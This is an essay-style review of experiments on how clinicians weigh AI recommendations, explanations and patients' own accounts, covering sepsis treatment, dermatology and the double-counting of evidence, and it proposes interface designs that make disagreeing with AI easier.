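Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis on screen, using cases from real hospital records. For each patient, the clinicians chose whether to start, increase, reduce, stop or leave unchanged intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The AI advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results, then estimates which of 25 dose combinations gives each group the best chance of survival. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what doctors had most often done for similar patients.

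Every clinician treated the first patient without AI and the second with only the AI's recommendation. For the third patient, the recommendation came with a chart of the five features that had most influenced how the model grouped the patient. For the fourth, it came with five possible treatments, the model's score for each, and how often clinicians had chosen each one in the past.

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the feature chart 0.83 points more useful than the bare recommendation and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But their choices matched the AI's in about 42% of cases whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no AI output. They made only 24 decisions with each display, so these percentages have a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

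The recordings show that many clinicians neither accepted nor rejected the advice as a whole. Seven ignored it in all three of their AI-assisted decisions, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three took either all of it or none, depending on how sure they were. The other 12 picked out parts of a recommendation to follow, change or postpone, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One of them didn't object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and see whether the patient responded within a couple of hours. Even among the negotiators, the researchers detected no influence from the AI in half of the decisions.

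These labels rest on three decisions per person, so they describe behavior in one session better than types of clinician. They also didn't follow seniority. Both clinicians who always accepted something from the AI were attending physicians, the most senior group, while two of the seven who ignored it were less senior.

The AI may have changed clinicians' choices without persuading them to follow its recommendations. Their choices matched what most of the attending physicians did 63% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time with it, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. Of the 36 AI-assisted choices that differed from the attending physicians' majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. If the drop is real, counting how often clinicians agreed with the AI would miss most of its influence.

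Part of the trouble with the feature chart was that it showed why the software had put a patient in a particular group, but not why patients in that group should get more fluid, which was what clinicians wanted to know. One clinician couldn't see why a low result on a kidney test would favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the AI. The chart of alternatives persuaded another clinician to give fluids instead of restarting vasopressors, partly because few clinicians had restarted them in similar cases. A hospital could supply that information about other doctors' habits without explaining a model.

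### Why the cases seemed harder

Clinicians rated cases as 1.08 points more difficult when they saw the chart of alternatives than when they had no AI (95% interval 0.46 to 1.71). The feature chart raised the rating by 0.79 points, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave clinicians more to consider, especially when the reasons didn't fit their view of the patient. One clinician had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in a large vein, found a kidney test on the chart instead, and spent extra effort guessing where the advice came from.

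Other causes are possible because the researchers randomised the order of the patients but not the order of the displays, so the chart of alternatives always came last. By then the clinicians may have been tired, or unsettled by earlier recommendations that contradicted them.

If explanations do make cases harder, the added difficulty could be useful or a waste of time. One clinician who ignored the AI said it had made them think more about starting vasopressors, when they would normally have given fluids without a second thought, but it did not change the treatment. Thinking again might lead the breathless woman's doctor to ask about her nights, or only to look longer at the coloured patch.

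*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a tool that predicts risks from a patient's records over many visits. It plots the risk over time, lists the factors behind it, lets clinicians open the trend for each factor, and adds a summary from a language model. Sixteen clinicians used it, either to assess patients with end-stage kidney disease or to estimate the risk of premature birth. They reported a lower mental workload and more confidence in their diagnoses, but were about as accurate as in the comparison condition.

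The two results don't necessarily conflict. In the sepsis study, clinicians had the same charts of the patient's condition with and without AI, so the AI could only add to what they had to read. AICare may have saved effort by organising years of records, regardless of any effect from its explanations. The rise in confidence is hard to count as a benefit because accuracy stayed the same. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians' confidence followed their accuracy more closely when they had written rationales, which is encouraging.

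Senior clinicians questioned AICare's data more actively than junior ones and took slightly longer, although total time did not differ significantly. Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors as trying to find fault with the AI's logic, and the juniors as using it to structure their own analysis. A log can't show why a doctor opened the trend for a blood test. The doctor might have been testing the AI, following up a thought about the patient, or learning an unfamiliar screen. The researchers also interviewed the clinicians, which makes their interpretation more plausible. Still, splitting 16 people by seniority leaves small groups, and the overall accuracy results don't indicate that the extra questioning caught more errors.

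### Where clinicians look when the AI is wrong

Eye tracking gives a more detailed record than clicks. It usually measures fixations, moments when the eye rests on one spot. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) report on one experiment in a simulated intensive care ward. A researcher played the nurse, and a mannequin was used for six patients with sepsis. For each patient, 38 physicians prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, saw an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and then prescribed again. The researchers had invented the recommended doses and made them dangerously high or low for two of the six patients.

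The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% in Festor and colleagues' abstract also includes cases in which the physician asked for senior help. The 19 physicians whose eye tracking worked made 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe (an average of 962 against 704).

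Most of the extra attention went to the recommended doses. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the experiment was too small to establish whether that difference was real. The physicians didn't look more at the patient's chart or the vital signs monitor after unsafe advice. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so perhaps they could recognise an extreme dose without looking anything up, though eye tracking can't show whether they relied on memory.

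The explanations in the simulation had little chance to help, because for any given patient they were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, and so gave no clue to a dangerous dose. In the Michigan experiment, the heat maps for biased ratings did contain a clue to the problem. The simulation therefore tested whether physicians turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, and found no clear sign that they do. It didn't test whether more informative explanations would have helped.

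*Dermatologist-like explainable AI* compared the same dermatologists with and without explanations. Each diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas with the AI's prediction alone. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again with the medical features behind the prediction and outlines showing where those features were. The table gives the average number of fixations per image.

| Dermatologist's diagnosis | Prediction alone | With explanation |
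|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Explanations added about three eye fixations whether or not the dermatologist agreed with the AI, which is unsurprising because they put more on the screen. Dermatologists made five or six more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, with or without explanations. Disagreeing may have made them look longer, or they may have noticed something while looking longer and disagreed as a result. For images that the AI got wrong, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports no significant difference between the two phases.

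Dermatologists' small gain in accuracy with explanations is therefore hard to attribute to closer scrutiny of the AI's errors. Some of the gain might also come from seeing the images a second time, though the researchers think the dermatologists would have remembered little of them. Among the 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye tracker, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

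Explanations that direct people to the evidence can change where they look. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card describing which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the lower edge of the lung.

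When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3. But many evidently looked again and still accepted the error, and participants with the card rejected the wrong advice only slightly more often, in 56.5% of cases compared with 51.2%. With 28 people in each group, that is about 95 rejections out of 168, compared with 86. Han and colleagues don't treat this difference as evidence that the card improved diagnosis.

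The card is also an unusual kind of explanation, because the researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves and there was no calculation to explain. It worked more like a colleague pointing at the X-ray and saying what to check.

### What acceptance and rejection leave out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers learn too little by measuring only trust, acceptance and accuracy on the AI's own task. They cite the negotiators in the sepsis study as one example, because a clinician who follows only part of a recommendation has neither accepted nor rejected it.

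In the simulated ward, the physicians stopped far more of the unsafe recommendations than the safe ones, but the weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the two. These results are compatible because a doctor can refuse an AI's dose and still move towards it. Suppose she prescribes 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 1,000, and settles on 190. She has rejected the advice, and her weight of advice is only 90 / 900 = 0.1, but she has nearly doubled the dose.

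The position paper also notes that participants in experiments usually see the advice while making a decision, whereas a doctor in a hospital might see it only after placing an order, when it is no use. Clinicians may also use explanations in ways that accuracy scores don't measure, such as to justify a decision to a colleague or discuss it with a patient.

Its most contentious claim is that experiments in which wrong diagnoses "mislead" clinicians leave out what happens next. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis might still order a test or an early follow-up that reveals the mistake. That is a fair criticism of experiments that end with the diagnosis, but the mistake could also lead to others. If the breathless woman's doctor accepts "pneumonia" and still orders a blood test for heart strain, the damage may be small. If the doctor skips the test because of that diagnosis, a score for the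 diagnosis alone understates the harm. Researchers would have to record which tests doctors order to know which happens more often. Sivaraman and colleagues propose keeping measures of reliance, but using them in more realistic settings and alongside other measures.

### What clinicians say influenced them

What clinicians say helped them often doesn't match what they do. In the simulated ward, physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how much they looked at each one. The lowest-rated type, at 1.4, described the past patients who had most influenced the AI. It received about six times as much attention as its size on the screen would predict, the highest ratio of the four. It also contained the most text, so physicians may have looked at it longer only because it took longer to read. Neither ratings nor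 gaze can show whether an explanation changed a prescription. The 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues measured that effect, and ratings predicted it poorly.

Self-reports have some value. The negotiators in the sepsis study, who made the most use of the explanations as evidence, rated the AI's recommendations 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 2.8 for everyone else. Thinking aloud also captures reasons before people have had time to revise them, although having to speak may change how they work. A clinician's silence about the AI doesn't show that it had no influence. In three of the 21 decisions by clinicians who ignored the AI, they never mentioned it but had still seen it.

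Clinicians' predictions about their own behaviour deserve more caution. Eleven of the sepsis clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One explained that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would go into the room, raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and do an ultrasound. Yet the physicians in the simulated ward, who had a chart and a monitor within reach, didn't look at them more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. These were different people facing more obvious errors, and doctors can learn less from a mannequin than from a patient. The comparison therefore doesn't prove the clinician wrong, but it does show why researchers need to observe what doctors do after a disagreement.

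So far, researchers have shown that dangerous advice attracts attention, that clinicians look longer at cases where they and the AI disagree, and that a prompt to check an X-ray makes them look at it again. It is still an inference that explanations change which diagnoses a doctor considers or when she stops looking for others. The trial that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice scored physicians' reasoning but didn't vary the explanations. A direct test would ask doctors to list the possible diagnoses before and after seeing a heat map, and then let them choose what to ask the patient next. Researchers could then see whether the map led the breathless woman's doctor to cross heart failure off her list, or to end the history before asking about sleep.

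## Whether the patient's account loses weight

Critics who think AI crowds out patients expect that, even if the breathless woman's doctor asks about sleep, her answer will count for less once the doctor has seen an AI output and its explanation. A direct test would vary both the explanation and what the patient says. Three searches of PubMed and one of arXiv in October 2026 found no experiment that had done so, though the searches weren't exhaustive. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) came close in one respect. Its 68 clinicians each read one of three written scenarios, including one in which a doctor, a patient and an AI system shared a decision about cancer treatment. But everyone who read that scenario read about the same patient, and they rated the AI.

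### When ignoring the patient is a mistake

Whether a doctor is wrong to set aside a patient's statement depends partly on whether the AI output already takes it into account.

Suppose the doctor starts by thinking heart failure and pneumonia equally likely, so the odds of heart failure are 1:1. The AI output counts 3:1 against heart failure, meaning that patients with pneumonia are three times as likely to get this output as patients with heart failure. The woman's statement that she wakes breathless and sleeps propped up counts 3:1 in favour. (These ratios are invented, and simpler than the earlier ones for the same patient.)

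If the AI never received her statement, the doctor should use both pieces of evidence:

1 × 1/3 × 3 = 1.

The odds are back to 1:1, a 50% chance of heart failure. But if the AI received the patient's statement about her nights and weighed it properly, the 3:1 against heart failure already accounts for it. The doctor should then stop at odds of 1:3, a 25% chance. Counting the statement again would bring the estimate back to 50%, twice the right figure.

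In many real cases, the AI has received only part of what the patient said. A tool that reads the notes may have received "short of breath" but nothing about pillows. The calculation for an AI that never received the statement assumes that, among patients with the same diagnosis, bad nights and the AI output are unrelated. If people with worse heart failure have both worse nights and whiter lungs on imaging, the statement's weight could be above or below 3:1 once the doctor has seen the output.

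An explanation could help by showing what information the AI received. If a feature attribution lists "breathless when lying flat" as lowering the chance of pneumonia, the doctor knows not to count it again. If the symptom isn't listed, the explanation is harder to interpret, because the record may have no field for it or the software may display only the five largest influences. A doctor who assumes the list includes everything that matters could conclude that the symptom is irrelevant to the diagnosis, even if the AI had no information about it.

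The doctor may not open the list. One clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said they might click for an explanation if the AI's risk rating differed from their own impression, but probably wouldn't if the two matched. A doctor who already suspected pneumonia would then not find out that the AI had no information about the woman's nights.

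Researchers can't tell from the final estimate alone whether the patient's account lost weight. Suppose the AI never received the woman's statement and two doctors both put the chance of heart failure at 25%. Dr Adams ignored the statement. Dr Baker gave the statement its full 3:1 weight but trusted the AI too much, treating its output as 9:1 against heart failure, so Dr Baker's odds were 1/9 × 3 = 1/3. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know what each doctor would have estimated if the woman had said nothing about her nights. Dr Adams would still have said 25%, while Dr Baker would have said 10%.

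Most experiments on AI advice measure only how much the advice changed the clinician's judgment. Their results could show that doctors overrate AI, as Dr Baker did, without showing that doctors discount what patients tell them.

### Physicians who kept trusting a wrong label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would stop believing an AI's classification when results contradicted it. Physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

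The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
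|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share given it | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, the physicians' own choices made the label look right. They treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so on average about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician who noticed only these totals would have seen support for the AI. To find the error, she had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. She had only about three untreated "high sensitivity" patients to compare with untreated patients in the other group.

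That can't explain the results with the useless drug, because about 21 of 30 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the drug as more effective for patients with the favourable label.

The evidence the physicians failed to use was a series of recoveries shown on a screen, which is quite different from a patient's testimony. The two are related, because doctors often ask patients whether a treatment has worked. If the breathless woman said she was no better after a week of antibiotics, that would be evidence against pneumonia. But the fictitious patients had no history and never spoke, and the AI gave no reasons for its labels.

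The mistake may not have had much to do with AI either. In earlier experiments by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same errors with labels that the researchers hadn't explicitly attributed to an AI. A trial with an extra group of physicians who believed a colleague had assigned the labels would show whether the source matters.

### AI beside a colleague, a urine test and a first impression

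Whether clinicians give more weight to AI than to another source depends on the source. The palliative care clinicians studied by Bruun and colleagues gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a colleague's, by 0.13 for both doctors and nurses. The researchers had told the algorithm group only that the tool was as accurate as a doctor or nurse, so a claim of superior accuracy can't explain the preference.

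Danish general practitioners (GPs) were more sceptical of AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 of them to judge six written cases of possible urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a test result. For some GPs the result came from a dipstick, the quick urine test they routinely use, and for others it came from an AI tool with the same stated accuracy. The GPs changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

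Neither experiment shows whether clinicians would trust a patient's account more or less than a familiar test, an algorithm or a colleague. Together, the results might suggest that clinicians trust the test most, the algorithm less and the colleague least, but the two experiments involved different tasks and professions. Each of Bruun's clinicians also saw advice from only one source, so none had to choose between an algorithm and a person.

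The Danish GPs based their first estimates on the symptoms, age and medical background given in each case. When they discounted the AI's result, they stayed closer to an estimate that rested partly on what the patient had reported. This is some evidence that doctors do not abandon such information as soon as an AI disagrees. However, the GPs had committed to a number before they saw the AI's result, which may have made the result easier to discount.

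Huang and colleagues also recreated the double-counting problem from the likelihood example, using a dipstick result instead of the patient's account. They told GPs that the AI had already used the dipstick result, then showed them both the AI's output and the dipstick result. The GPs changed their estimates almost exactly as much as when the two results were independent.

At the stated accuracy, 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected patients test positive, so a positive result doubles the odds of infection. A GP who starts at 50% should move to 67% after a positive AI result. If the AI has already used a positive dipstick result, seeing that result should not change her estimate, but she will reach 80% if she counts it as new evidence. The GPs were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after seeing both positive results than after seeing only the AI's.

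If doctors treated testimony as these GPs treated the dipstick result, they would give the breathless woman's account too much weight when the AI had already used it. Her doctor would say 50% when the right answer was 25%. Critics of AI fear the opposite, that doctors will give such accounts too little weight. The result also gives less reason to hope that explanations will help, because these GPs already knew what the AI had used and didn't act on that knowledge. But doctors may treat a patient's words differently, since they can suspect a patient of exaggerating.

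Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, studied conditions that doctors diagnose largely from what patients tell them. They gave 420 American primary care physicians a written case of a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The physicians decided whether the patient should have treatment (an antidepressant or a referral), saw an AI's recommendation, and decided again. The table shows how many changed their minds.

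| First decision | AI advised against treatment | AI advised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Against treatment | 18% | 67% |
| For treatment | 22% | 5% |

Physicians were much readier to add treatment on the AI's advice than to withdraw it. If a patient's description of her distress had convinced a physician that she needed help, AI advice against treatment usually didn't change that. If she had instead convinced the physician that she could manage without drugs, AI advice to treat might have been more likely to outweigh her account. This is speculative, because Ryan and colleagues did not vary the patient's words or ask which parts of the case had been persuasive. There was also no agreed right answer, so some of the changes in physicians' decisions may have been improvements.

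The researchers also varied how much they told physicians about the AI, and a longer description made no detectable difference. The description came before the recommendation and covered the tool, so it didn't explain the advice about this patient. The physicians' own reports understated the AI's influence. Among those who first decided against treatment and then saw the AI recommend it, 67% changed their decision, but only 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI.

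### Patients' reports against devices, doctors and faces

The study closest in design to the missing experiment is *Designing a mHealth clinical decision support system for Parkinson's disease* (Timotijevic, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2020). In it, 18 prescribing clinicians read 15 short cases containing a patient's own report, data from a wearable device, or both, and rated how likely they were to change each patient's care plan. In one case, a man said he was falling more often, but a sensor in his shoe had recorded fewer falls.

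They were about equally likely to change it when only the patient reported a decline as when only the device did. They were more likely to act when the two sources agreed and less likely when they conflicted. So a patient's report of getting worse had less effect when a device contradicted it, which is reasonable if the device is accurate. The results for conflicting cases don't show which source the clinicians trusted more, because Timotijevic and colleagues don't separate cases where the patient indicated a decline from those where the device did.

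Eighteen clinicians are also too few to rule out a moderate preference for devices. The researchers collected the data between 2015 and 2017, and the devices recorded symptoms without offering a diagnosis or reasons. Clinicians might give more weight to an AI that interprets the same recordings and explains its conclusion.

Other research has compared patients' reports with human opinion. Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues (2021), in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, showed medical students and people outside medicine videos of faces in pain and asked them to rate how much each person was suffering. Participants then saw two other ratings side by side, one from the person in the video and the average from 20 medical practitioners. Half an hour later, the researchers asked them without warning to rate the same faces again.

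In the larger experiment, a person's rating of their own pain and the practitioners' average rating of it had similar effects on the 120 participants' answers, even though only that person could feel the pain. Participants who doubted that the expressions were genuine relied more on the practitioners' rating. The medical students didn't differ significantly from the others in how they used the two ratings, so training alone doesn't seem to explain the results. If AI outputs influence doctors the way the practitioners' average influenced participants, they may do most harm to patients whom a doctor already distrusts, but nobody in this experiment saw an AI output.

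A patient's facial expression can be enough to make nurses discount the patient's report of pain. In *Differences in nurses’ perceptions of self-reported pain and the administered morphine dose*, Korean nurses assessed a smiling patient and a grimacing patient who both rated their pain as 8. The nurses thought the grimacing patient's pain was 7.1 and the smiling patient's was 5.9, but in the notes they recorded 8.0 for the grimacing patient and 7.7 for the smiling one. The records therefore showed little of the nurses' doubt about the smiling patient's rating.

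Medical tests can lead doctors to discount what patients tell them. In *Thwarted credibility work and double binds in medically unexplained pain in Japan*, patients describe doctors who demanded visible proof of their pain and then treated negative results as proof that nothing was wrong. Since doctors may already do this with ordinary tests, an experiment that finds them doing it with AI would have to compare the two to show that AI is the cause.

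Patients expect AI to raise similar problems. Adolescents and caregivers interviewed for *What patients and caregivers want to know* worried that clinicians would put algorithms' findings above patients' own accounts, and the adolescents wanted to be able to challenge results that contradicted their experience. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, participants emphasised mutual trust with their care team, particularly when the software's warning of a relapse was false. These interviews are good evidence of what patients fear and what might reassure them, but not of how often clinicians disregard patients' accounts.

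### How AI could support an account

AI could also make doctors take patients more seriously. The Parkinson's clinicians were more willing to act when a device confirmed what the patient had said. If the breathless woman's doctor was inclined to dismiss her symptoms at night as anxiety, a tool that estimated a high risk of heart failure from an old heart tracing might change the doctor's mind.

Whether the patient's account loses weight depends a lot on what developers train a model to predict. A model trained to copy doctors' diagnoses will tend to reproduce their blind spots, including any habit of disbelieving certain patients. Developers can instead train a model to predict what patients report. For example, doctors often grade the severity of knee arthritis by looking for a few standard changes on an X-ray. Some people have severe pain but few of those changes, and a doctor might suspect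 them of exaggerating. If a model trained on X-rays predicted new patients' reported pain much better than this grade does, that would show that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade leaves out. Some of the patients whom doctors had doubted would then have physical evidence to support their accounts.

Researchers would need to check that the model had found something in the knee, because it might have learned to recognise a clinic whose patients have more pain, much as the Mount Sinai model recognised an X-ray machine. Even if the model were sound, patients with low pain scores might find it harder to be believed than before doctors had the scores. Pozzi's objection to opioid scores would also apply, since patients would need a matching score to be credible.

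### Patients who bring an AI's explanation of their own

Patients may also bring their own AI output to the doctor, such as a chatbot's diagnosis and the reasons for it. Doctors seem to take this better than one might expect. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* includes answers from 524 people who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor. Of these, 58% described the doctor's reaction as positive and collaborative, 24% as neutral, 6% as dismissive and 3% as defensive. Patients who expected a bad reaction may not have mentioned the chatbot, so these figures probably overstate how well doctors react. A friendly reaction also doesn't mean that the information affected the diagnosis.

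Physicians are divided about patients' use of AI tools. Of the 393 physicians surveyed in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 56% agreed that the tools empower patients to make decisions about their health, but 33% disagreed that the information is reliable and 47% were neutral. About 41% thought the tools had a good influence on the relationship between doctor and patient, and 29% disagreed.

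A chatbot could help the breathless woman by asking how she sleeps. She might never have connected the pillows with her breathing, but after that question she would mention them to the clinician in her first sentence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* cites earlier research on online health information suggesting that patients who look things up beforehand may be better prepared and more confident in the consultation.

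But if she begins by saying that a chatbot has diagnosed heart failure, a doctor who distrusts chatbots may dismiss what she says about her pillows along with the diagnosis. A doctor who trusts chatbots may instead count her account twice. If the chatbot suggested heart failure only because of what she typed about her nights, its answer adds little to what she tells the doctor. If the doctor treats that answer as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the doctor's estimate of the chance of heart failure rises from 50% to 75% without any new evidence about the patient.

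The doctor can avoid both mistakes by asking what the patient told the chatbot. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends treating the chatbot exchange as part of the history. The clinician would ask for the prompt, the data the patient entered and the complete answer, then ask what the patient has already done about it and what she found convincing or worrying. Asking the breathless woman these questions would bring the conversation back to the pillows. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, would like consumer AI to help patients prepare for this conversation by describing what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask.

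The chatbot's wording might change how a patient describes a symptom or sees a mole, and her original account may then be harder to recover. The doctor can ask the woman to describe last night from the beginning, but having read a question like "Do you wake up gasping for air?" may still influence her answer.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could use a filmed consultation with the breathless woman. In one version, she says that she wakes breathless and sleeps propped up on pillows. In the other, she spends the same time describing her journey to the hospital. Everything else is identical, including an AI output that counts 3:1 against heart failure. Researchers would randomly assign each doctor to one version of the film and one of four displays:

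- no AI output;
- the AI output alone;
- the output with a feature attribution;
- the output with one sentence stating whether the AI received what the patient said about her nights.

The AI would receive the patient's whole account for half of the doctors who see its output, and only her X-ray and test results for the other half. The feature attribution would include what she said about her nights whenever the AI had used it. The one-sentence display describes the inputs but gives no reasons for the output, so doctors' responses to it would show whether they need an explanation or only a description of the inputs.

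The main outcome would be each doctor's estimate of the chance of heart failure. Doctors would give it privately as well as in the notes, because the Korean nurses wrote something different from what they believed. The researchers would convert the estimates to odds and divide the typical odds among doctors who heard about the pillows by the typical odds among those who heard about the journey. This ratio is the weight of the patient's account. With the invented figures, it should be 3 if the AI never received the account and 1 if the AI had already used it. The researchers would check the figure of 3 against doctors who saw no AI, since real doctors may give the pillows more or less weight.

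The ratio distinguishes Dr Adams from Dr Baker. A doctor who overrates the AI will give lower estimates of heart failure for both versions of the film, but the ratio will stay at 3. It falls only if she gives less weight to what the patient says.

Amann and colleagues should expect the feature attribution to bring the ratio close to 3 when the AI never received the account and close to 1 when it did. Doctors who saw only the output couldn't know whether the AI had received the account, so their ratio should be the same in both cases.

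Ghassemi and colleagues should expect the feature attribution to lower the estimates of heart failure for both versions of the film, because it makes the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia more convincing, but they would have no reason to expect the ratio to fall. If the single sentence about inputs worked as well as the feature attribution, that would support relying on tested systems with clear labels.

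Pozzi should expect the ratio to fall towards 1 even when the AI never received the patient's account. If it fell further with the feature attribution than with the output alone, the explanation itself would be reducing the weight doctors give to the account. Hummel would still ask whether prejudice was involved, which the researchers could examine by filming patients of different races and sexes. They could also add a group of doctors who see the same finding in a radiologist's report, to learn whether the effect is specific to AI.

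The feature attribution could also do harm by making doctors less likely to ask about the patient's sleep. To test this, researchers could have another group of doctors question an actor trained to mention the pillows only if asked about sleep, and count how many ask. A doctor who doesn't ask won't hear about the pillows, and so will give that part of the patient's account no weight, even without disbelieving her.

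The Danish GPs' behaviour suggests another possible result, in which the ratio stays near 3 whether or not the AI has already used the patient's account. That would count against both Amann's prediction and Pozzi's. The doctors would be giving weight to what the patient said about her nights, but they would count it twice when the AI had already used it.

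## Interfaces and procedures that make disagreement easier

A label on the screen could show the breathless woman's doctor that the classifier never received the patient's account. That might not be enough, since the Danish GPs knew which information their AI tool had used and still counted the same dipstick result twice. To contest an output, a doctor also needs her own view to compare with it and a procedure that lets her objection change the treatment.

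### Recording a judgement first

The simplest design hides the output until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. If she has already written "probably heart failure", an output of "pneumonia, 80%" contradicts her entry, and she has to decide whether to change it. Without that entry, she may not notice that she was leaning toward a different diagnosis. The dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues suggested, but didn't establish, that physicians defer less when they answer first.

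People often abandon their first answer after seeing an AI's, even when they have recorded it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI's decision and heat map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, found a similar pattern in treatment choices. They gave 32 physicians 12 invented scenarios about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians chose between two treatments using data from a simulated clinical trial, then chose again after seeing a simulated model's predictions. When the predictions conflicted with the trial data, most physicians switched to the treatment the predictions supported, often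 before reading about how the model had been trained or validated.

Some of those changes may have been sensible, because in eight of the scenarios the patient wouldn't have qualified for the trial. But in four of those eight, the model's training data included no similar patients either. Physicians rated the model more reliable after reading about its quality, but most couldn't describe the validation they had just read about.

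Recording doctors' first answers at least lets a hospital see what the AI changed, especially if doctors also give their reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons when they reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Residents who changed a rating gave various reasons, including that the AI had highlighted something they had missed. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, which suggests they felt reassured without looking again.

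A stricter design makes the doctor reason about the case before she sees the AI's output. Buçinca and colleagues proposed these "cognitive forcing functions" in 2021 to reduce over-reliance. When a doctor is seeing a breathless patient, for example, the software might ask her which findings count against pneumonia and show its score only after she answers. The question interrupts the doctor for every patient, including the majority whom the AI gets right, and a doctor in a hurry can type anything to get past it.

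### Warning about a particular recommendation

Interrupting doctors only when the advice is doubtful would disrupt their work less. The researchers who had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to trained physicians in Pakistan later tested a warning of this kind. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians trained in using language models diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case, but three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

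One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light rating each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to choose the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 55% would average 80%, and the light would be red.

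Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the abstract gives a single average for all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those rose by about 15 points, roughly half the drop that errors probably caused in the earlier trial. But some of the gain may have come from physicians following correct advice more readily. The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

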